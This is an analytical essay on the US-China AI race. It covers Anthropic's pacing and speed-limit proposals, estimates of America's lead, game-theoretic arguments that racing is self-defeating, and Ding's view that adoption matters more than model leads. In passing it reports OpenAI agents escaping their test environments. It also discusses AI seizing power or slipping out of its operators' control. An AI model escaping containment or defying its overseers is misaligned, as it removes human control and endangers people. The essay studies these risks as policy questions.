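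Anthropic committed at once to the first step, letting evaluators in, which would reduce its own lead very little. The second step would use up some of America's lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. If the Americans slow down by more than that, Chinese projects pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through the chip controls and limits on copying that Anthropic had already recommended in May.

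Amodei hopes this plan will provide an extra year or two, but he also says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept going at the same speed, American pacing could add only those six to 12 months, and adding them would use up the whole lead. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from something else that slows China down.

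Qian also notes that one way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei wants to restrain. Chip controls avoid this contradiction because they widen the lead by slowing China.

### The second essay and a speed limit

By the end of November, Amodei had turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He still rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

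The speed limit, the most specific proposal, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied.

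Six weeks is nearly as long as a firm typically stays in first place, so the delay would be a real sacrifice if Anthropic could otherwise have started in November. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date. But Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the schedule changed. Part of the delay also protects Anthropic's own position, since better security makes its models harder to steal.

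The 60 to 90 days without a new model would set a company's research back by less than that, because it could keep using its older models and would lose only the extra speed the new one provides. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, 90 days without it would set the company back by about 15 days; if it doubles the speed, the setback would be 45 days. The rule would therefore delay companies most when AI was accelerating fastest, which is when Amodei most wants it to apply.

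### What safety rules cost a lead

Most safety laws require much less than a slowdown. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the effect of laws that make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests would cost OpenAI $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6, which had not yet been released. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for likely future demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

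If America has ten times China's compute and safety rules make training 2 per cent more expensive, its effective advantage falls to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Since each further tenfold increase is worth about the same amount of time, the loss can be put in days:

log₁₀(1.02) ≈ 0.0086, and 0.0086 × 1 to 2 years ≈ 3 to 6 days

Even if the rules cost 10 per cent, the loss would be two to four weeks. This is a strong answer to people who say that any safety law will give China the lead. It doesn't show that pacing would cause only a short delay, because a company that has to wait loses time however much money it has.

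### Can the United States afford to slow down?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the US can pace AI development without unacceptable harm to its national security. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and examines only its effect on national security. He also assumes that companies would limit the compute they devote to research while continuing to sell and use their existing models.

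Parrack first argues that rushing isn't always faster. After its agents escaped from their test environments, OpenAI had to pause work and cancel a release, which he thinks delayed it by weeks to months. A steadier developer might avoid such setbacks. That could make up for a mild slowdown, but would hardly make up for a long one.

Parrack then argues that America's main advantage is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and many experiments run at the same time partly repeat one another. The 3.5 and 1.9 figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute, since √3.5 ≈ 1.9.

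The same rule makes slowing down cheap. The American lab can give up a large share of its compute and lose much less of its speed:

| Share of its compute the American lab spends on research | Its research compute compared with the Chinese lab's | Its research speed compared with the Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |

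In the middle row, the American lab can use 43 per cent of its compute for safety and security and still pull ahead. In the last row, it can use 71 per cent this way and keep whatever lead it had.

The rest of the argument is about using AI rather than improving it. Even if America's models were no better than China's, America could run about nine times as many AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. That leaves America 8.5 units to run its models and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack expects this to give America several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

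The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If three Chinese labs of equal size combined, the American lab's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only 8 per cent faster. The United States would still have far more compute in total, but to pool it, the country would need to let its own companies work together, which Amodei says would require government support.

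The second objection, and the most serious of the three, is that export controls might fail while America is slowing down. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China would cut America's compute advantage from 10–30 times to about twice. A lead that small would leave little room to slow down for safety. The only good answer is to keep the controls, so Parrack's conclusion holds only for a government that does.

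The third is that America might lose its lead by accident. A lab that had held compute in reserve could put it back into research, and at 1.9 times its rival's speed it would close a three-month gap in a little over three months. America could also rely on its larger number of AI workers. Neither would help much if the rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly in the meantime.

The evidence so far does not fit Parrack's model well. If American labs did research almost twice as fast, their lead should grow by several months every year, and it hasn't. Chinese labs' copying from American models probably explains much of this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't copy.

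If that is right, China would also slow down when America did. In ChinaTalk's example, China gains six months of progress by following American developers closely. If American companies then delay each new model by another six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying releases might not shrink it at all. However, delaying releases would improve safety less than limiting compute, because companies could keep building stronger models in private. The estimate of China's gain from following is also rough, since it relies on a few experiments in copying.

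### The case against slowing down

80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If AI will decide who holds power, a country takes a large risk by giving up any of such a small lead. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) accordingly sides with Trump against the first pacing essay.

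Critics of the second essay made much the same points in Freedom Bunker. They argued that an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and that 60 to 90 days is a large part of a lead that lasts a few months. Some also suspected that Anthropic wanted the government to hold back its competitors while Anthropic caught up. That suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good idea.

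Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support preparing for a slowdown and want to extend America's lead so that it has more time to manage risks. But they aren't sure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, partly because the government might regulate badly. They would slow only the riskiest research, and only after it had passed a danger threshold set in advance.

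Both sides accept that China might overtake the United States, but they disagree about how likely that is and how bad it would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose that giving up three months of the lead cuts the chance of losing control from 10 to 8 per cent and raises the chance of China taking over from 10 to 15 per cent. Slowing down is a mistake if the two outcomes are equally bad, but it is slightly the better choice if losing control is three times as bad. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people with the same facts can disagree strongly.

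In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks those who think AI will be decisive why they assume the United States would still control a technology powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. Bauschard aims the question at Amodei, but it is harder for Sacks to answer, because Amodei at least wants to use part of the lead to work on keeping control of AI.

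Opponents of slowing down have a stronger argument when they say that the lead is hard to measure. Published estimates of the American lead range from three to ten months. A government that spent six months on safety could end up four months ahead of China or three months behind, and it might not know which until afterwards.

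## The case that seeking a lead is self-defeating

Critics of racing argue that China will respond to an American attempt to get ahead, and that its response will depend on what it thinks the winner will gain. They think it is a mistake to treat China's behaviour as fixed, as people usually do when they argue about how many months the United States can safely lose.

Suppose China could stop an American AI project by attacking its data centres, at a 10 per cent risk of a war that would do China 100 units of harm (the numbers are invented). The expected harm from attacking is 10 units. China should let the project go ahead if losing the race would do it 5 units of harm, but it has a reason to attack if losing would do it 50, even though it is no more aggressive in that case.

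The belief that losing would be disastrous justifies a race, but it also makes the race dangerous, because the rival has the same reason to fear losing. When Bessent says that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory, he also tells China how much it could lose if the United States won.

### A race on its own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) develops this argument in detail. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know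 this and care above all about survival. They then argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should be afraid to race.

Such an advantage has to arrive suddenly as well as prevent nuclear retaliation, since a gradual improvement would give rivals time to match it or interfere. China and Russia would therefore have to act before the American system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries might choose a limited attack, using hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories. They might expect America not to start a nuclear war over such an attack, which would make it more tempting.

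Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might hide the project, but that would be very hard with so many buildings, chips and people involved, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

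People who want a lead in order to buy time face a serious problem, because a lead long enough to be useful may also be long enough to provoke a rival. A rival 12 months behind has little hope of winning and more reason to interfere. A rival three months behind may be content to keep racing, but then the leader can't stop for six months of safety work.

Better security creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears, but if it can't, sabotage or an attack becomes one of its few remaining ways to keep up.

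Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the fear of war but give good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Hacking might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes, however, that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

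War could also start through miscalculation. AI capability is harder for governments to measure than planes and missiles, so each side might enter a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, believing that it would win. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would encourage armed forces to hand more decisions to machines, leaving leaders less time to correct a mistake. War through miscalculation seems more likely than a planned attack, because it doesn't require anybody to believe in superintelligence.

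Katzke and Futerman next consider the danger of losing control of AI. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions behind racing give two reasons to worry about it more. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones if it stopped obeying. And if capability rises suddenly, methods of control that worked on weaker systems may fail before anyone can develop new ones. The first point is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, because a leader could stop before the sudden rise, as Amodei wants, although a race makes stopping harder.

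### A decisive lead in anyone's hands

Katzke and Futerman think that winning could end American democracy, even if the United States avoids a war and its system does exactly what its operators want. They agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. But a system that could overpower foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it an overwhelming advantage over other Americans. The controller might be a company, the head of a government project or part of the security services.

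Elections offer limited protection, since an elected government with a superintelligent system could make sure it never lost another election. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligent system would likewise need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles is work for lawyers, philosophers and the public as well as engineers, but a race would force developers to work quickly and in secret.

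This is a problem for a careful company as much as for a careless one. If Anthropic solved alignment and built the first superintelligence, its leaders would control a system that reliably obeyed them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI is unlikely to seize power for itself, people may be more likely to use it to seize power.

The argument for a democratic lead is a good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, provided that courts and the press could still restrain the government afterwards, but it does little to justify creating the power that victory would bring sooner than necessary. This objection is much weaker against a lead like today's, because being six months ahead does not give anyone the power to defy the courts.

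### What a race is worth once its risks count

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing to AGI serves a country's own interests, leaving aside what is good for the world. By their definition, a country races if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. They list five ways in which AGI might cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something equally bad:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
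- Someone uses obedient AI to take power.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand over control to AI systems that individually do as they are told.

Solving alignment directly addresses only the first of the five catastrophes. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Solving alignment completely would reduce it to 19 per cent. Obedient AI might help prevent the other four, but preventing them also requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which AI can't speed up very much.

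Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the claim that faster development helps safety research because it gives researchers better models to study. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, which are of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind.

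They then build up a table of pay-offs in stages. Each number is the value of an outcome to one of two countries, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters:

| What the numbers take into account | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
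| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Counting the risks lowers the payoff from a race to 1 for both countries, but that is still more than the 0 a country gets by holding back while its rival races, so danger alone doesn't give either of them a reason to hold back.

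The next change is to account for doubts that a lead would bring dominance. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and they could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got there. If AI improved itself very quickly, people might lose control of it, and then no country would dominate. With these doubts included, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. But racing is still the safer choice, because it does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races.

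Restraint becomes the better choice only in the bottom row, and only if the rival also holds back. In that row, each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reach the same result with different numbers.

How much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the bottom row's numbers, restraint is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better if *p* is more than one in three. In Katzke and Futerman's version, mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2, so *p* only has to be more than one in nine. If being left behind is a disaster worth −10 in the bottom row, rather than 0, the order of the numbers stays the same but *p* has to be more than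 about 85 per cent. Two governments can therefore both prefer a world without a race and still race, because neither is sure enough that the other will hold back.

Even a distrustful country should also hold back if a race would be much worse than losing because it could end in human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their table. If the outcome in which both countries race is worth −1, restraint is the better choice in the bottom row whatever the rival does.

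Governments may not believe that seeking a lead is self-defeating. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

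### Whether China is racing, and what China objects to

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't believe a race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many models away. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still see no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

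China wants to be ahead in AI, as its 2017 plan made clear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software. It also cites an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that calls AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. This is evidence of intense competition, but a government can compete in chips, factories and ordinary AI without gambling on superintelligence. Public statements can't settle what China might be doing in secret.

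Chinese officials object to American policy on different grounds from the Western critics. The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. In November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, speaking for China at the AI safety summit in Britain, said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI.

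To a suspicious Chinese official, American calls to race and American calls to slow down have the same purpose, which is to keep the United States ahead. The United States withholds chips in a race so that China falls behind, and a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Such an official could find plenty of evidence in Amodei's plan, under which American companies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed while chip controls held China back.

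This objection is convenient for China, which is behind. China has also favoured its own developers. For example, its final rules for generative AI in 2023 dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft. But Chinese officials can have a stake in the argument and still be right about what the American policies would do. Americans who want China to slow down will have to offer it something better than staying behind permanently.

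### Who promoted the race story

Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely created the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying came from technology companies. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that leading American companies pushed the story before the Trump administration adopted it, and quotes Trump's boast that "America is the country that started the AI race".

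Some of the best evidence comes from what AI companies told the US government in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI plan. According to Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also said state AI laws could harm the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google spoke of a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies.

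Technology companies were citing competition with China as a reason not to restrict them before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing on privacy included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries.

The companies' financial interest explains why they repeat the argument. It doesn't make the argument false, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence. Government testing bodies have measured the American lead, and China's own documents show that it wants to catch up. The claim that China is racing for superintelligence has much less independent support, so it deserves more suspicion.

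### Giving up rules for speed

Abiri is most concerned with how politicians use the race to oppose safety rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that the national security benefit of every extra month of speed outweighs the risks that rules would prevent.

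He argues that this is true only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down substantially, and being first adds more security than careless development takes away. If any of these conditions fails, the sacrifice isn't worthwhile.

As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites a fall in America's advantage on the Arena website from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in 13 months. Percentages of Arena ratings mean very little, but the gap of about six months in other tests is better evidence for his claim. Alexander estimates that rules would delay developers by three to six days, which suggests that modest rules hardly slow them, though a long compulsory wait would.

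It is harder to say whether being first adds security. Abiri expects deregulation to make hacking and disinformation easier at first, then to make biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually to make losing control of AGI more likely. A country that drops its safeguards to gain a few months will still lack them when its rivals catch up. But defenders can make good use of a few months, as the makers of Firefox did with Mythos.

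The other country can then cite this deregulation as a reason to relax its own rules. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation." He thinks the same fear weakens international agreements. He says the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 summit in Britain was to meet again.

Abiri makes a good case against scrapping safety rules to win, but not against every attempt to stay ahead. A government can restrict chip exports and require safety tests at the same time.

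### If the rival goes on anyway

The main reply to all these critics is that if one country holds back, the other can continue. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the world would still face most of the dangers of advanced AI, and China would control the technology. Joining the race would add only a little danger while making Chinese domination much less likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is never certain to race whatever a country does, and they don't say what the country should do if that were certain. In their view, racing convinces a rival that it must race too, and holding back makes it less likely to. A country that holds back can also offer an agreement with inspections and penalties, or threaten to disable a dangerous project. Katzke and Futerman concede more, since in their model a country should race if its rival does. They advise seeking an agreement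 that each side can verify, rather than stopping alone and hoping the other side follows.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung contributed to this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the triple risk, so the three are not fully independent.

The critics have little direct evidence that American restraint would make China less likely to race. Chinese officials who think restraint is a trap might carry on regardless, or speed up while they had the chance. But Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they might slow down without meaning to. So the reply that China would continue at full speed is too strong, although the critics are too hopeful if they expect China to follow a good example.

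Rivals can take some useful steps without trusting each other. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States didn't want a Soviet officer to launch a missile without orders, just as it has no interest in a Chinese company losing control of its AI. The comparison is imperfect because a lock on a warhead doesn't make it more powerful, while a method that makes AI more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.

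Katzke and Futerman don't object to a general American lead in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. The United States could keep its lead in chips and ordinary AI while agreeing with China not to build anything that would give either a decisive advantage. The agreement would work only if both governments could recognise when ordinary development was turning into something more dangerous, which will become harder as AI does more of the research.

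## The view that adoption matters more than a lead in models

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that used a new technology across the whole economy, even if somebody else had invented it. He doubts the assumption, shared by advocates of a race and most of their critics, that the country with the best AI models will also be the most powerful.

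Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They kept improving for decades and had uses in almost every industry, but they had their full effect only after people had changed many other things to suit them. For example, a factory got much more out of electricity once every machine had its own motor, but that required new machine tools and engineers who understood them. American manufacturers didn't electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs.

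Ding therefore thinks a country benefits more from many competent engineers than from a few brilliant inventors. Germany was famous for its chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and they applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans.

### Japan and the computer

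In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It came fairly close in the early 1990s, when its output per person reached about 85 per cent of America's and its total output about 71 per cent.

But American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely, especially outside the electronics industry. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. The benefits were slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the 1990s.

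Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025) is an exchange in which several scholars question this account and Ding responds. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with America, a much larger country, and blames Japan's later stagnation on governments that avoided reform. China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65 per cent of America's, is further behind than Japan's was at its peak.

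The Japanese case also doesn't separate adoption from invention well, because American companies both invented much of modern computing and used it widely. The German case is a better test, because Germany had the best chemists but didn't gain the most.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Even if companies are slow to adopt AI, an army might be quicker. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked for evidence in the history of electricity from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

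In the early twentieth century, people expected electricity to be used as a weapon. In 1911 the magazine *Technical World* imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up the enemy's ammunition stores. Instead, armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, and it helped factories mass-produce weapons.

Armed forces were slow to adopt even these. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. The leading armed forces didn't widely adopt important electrical equipment until just before the First World War, and some others took until after the Second.

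Russia was early with several inventions and still fell behind. In 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from Russian experts on electric mines, and in 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in battle. But it had few electrical engineers and imported many of its components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers, the Russian army had little signalling equipment and too few people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans learned its marching orders.

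To check whether Russia did badly with electricity simply because it was poor and badly organised, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which arrived at about the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with submarines. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there during the war. A navy could run submarines with a small group of specialists, whereas electrifying an army took a whole industry. Submarines also changed naval power faster, within about a decade of the first modern ones.

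If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe caution that they studied only one case, and that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act on their own.

### Ding's objections to Anthropic

In May 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published its scenarios for 2028, Ding challenged seven of its assumptions in his ChinAI newsletter piece *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

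Ding objects most strongly to the predicted timing of advanced AI. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it in 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. A delay of a year or so is weak evidence against such a forecast, but Ding is right that Anthropic's case for acting immediately depends on the timing.

Ding also rejects Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI capability into military use within weeks. Anthropic's source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. Even if they haven't, updating a drone is much easier than changing how an army plans, moves and supplies itself.

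Anthropic also assumes that if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will win by adopting them faster. Ding replies that China has a poor record of adopting new technology. It has strong cloud computing companies, such as Alibaba, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he compared China to the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also better at innovating than at spreading its innovations.

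His other four objections are shorter:

- Anthropic offers a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Ding sees the same mistake as in the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He adds that the two countries' products are already mixed together: the American company Perplexity offers its customers a model from Moonshot.
- Anthropic believes that the Chinese government would have had first use of a Chinese Mythos. Ding partly agrees, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to AI companies. But he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.
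- Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to copying. Ding objects that its proposals could hurt American developers, and that a company which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books is a poor judge of copying. Neither point shows that copying is unimportant.
- Anthropic expects a close race to make developers less careful. Ding doubts that a large American lead would be safer, and thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

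Ding gives less attention to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development and adoption. He answers it with one example, an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which it worked. Ding concludes that a whole economy or army would need a long time to make such changes. But the three engineers did make them and produced a working product, so the example also supports the opposing view.

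### Who is ahead in adoption

Other analysts agree that adoption matters but think China is better at it than Ding does. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation divide the contest into five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*:

| Race | How Kahl and Mitre see it |
|---|---|
| Building the best models | The US is ahead, but only by months |
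| Using AI in the armed forces and intelligence services | The US buys new technology slowly, while China can require companies to work with its military |
| Using AI in the economy | The US is strong in software, but China is ahead in manufacturing |
| Supplying other countries | US companies concentrate on rich countries, while China offers poorer ones subsidised systems that are good enough |
| Cutting corners on safety | Both countries should avoid this race |

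They warn that the United States could win the first race and lose the wider contest. Ding disagrees with them about the armed forces. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.

Kahl took the argument further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026). He expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of AI, and calls this an asymmetric form of bipolarity. American companies, which have about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute compared with about 10 per cent for Chinese companies, would provide the most advanced services. Chinese companies would sell cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure.

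In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) suggest that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use. China has more robots per worker than Germany or Japan and installs more robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States.

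The robot figures conflict with Ding's earlier claim that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt robots, among other technologies. The hospital figure is less impressive, because fewer than one in a hundred of China's more than 30,000 hospitals are on that list. Klaassen and McDonald also report that 40 per cent of American and European firms use AI in their work, but give no comparable figure for China. On this evidence, China is ahead in factories and probably behind in office software, and nobody has shown which country is ahead overall.

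### What the theory implies for chip controls

If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, a policy that gives the United States a short-term advantage loses much of its value. Ding worries that chip controls encourage China to build its own advanced chips, and encourage other suppliers to arrange their business so that future controls won't apply to them. These effects would hurt the United States just as AI began to change the balance of power.

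Suppose that chip controls give the United States an advantage worth 10 units a year for five years. They then cost it 5 units a year for ten years, because China has built a stronger chip industry than it would have built otherwise (the numbers are invented). The advantage and the cost count only in years when AI affects national power:

| When AI affects national power | Gain in years 1–5 | Loss in years 6–15 | Total |
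|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the first five years, because the contest is then over | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| Throughout | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only after year 5 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

The same controls are a success in the top row and a failure in the bottom row. Anthropic and Ding could therefore disagree about whether to keep the controls even if they agreed on how the controls affect China's chip industry. They also disagree about those effects, since Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chipmakers will catch up.

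The theory is not a complete argument against controls, because a country needs chips to run AI as well as to train it, so a shortage also slows adoption. Kahl, who believes there are many races rather than one, still criticises the December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. He fears the sales will help Chinese companies spread their technology abroad and put AI into factories.

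The theory gives clearer advice about what a government should do at home. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) draws the lesson that countries should train many engineers and invest in spreading technology across the economy. A government can do this whether or not it restricts chip exports. But Drezner points out that the benefits might take decades, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

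Inventing something first may be no more decisive for a company than for a country. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small company, used it to overtake Google. They also note that customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, and can easily switch to another model.

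### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

People who want a large lead can reply that electricity spread slowly because humans had to do all the work of adopting it, including building power stations, training engineers and persuading admirals. AI runs on computers and networks that most offices already have, and it can write software and teach people to use it. In the exchange over Ding's book, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its ability to copy itself becomes the main cause of its spread.

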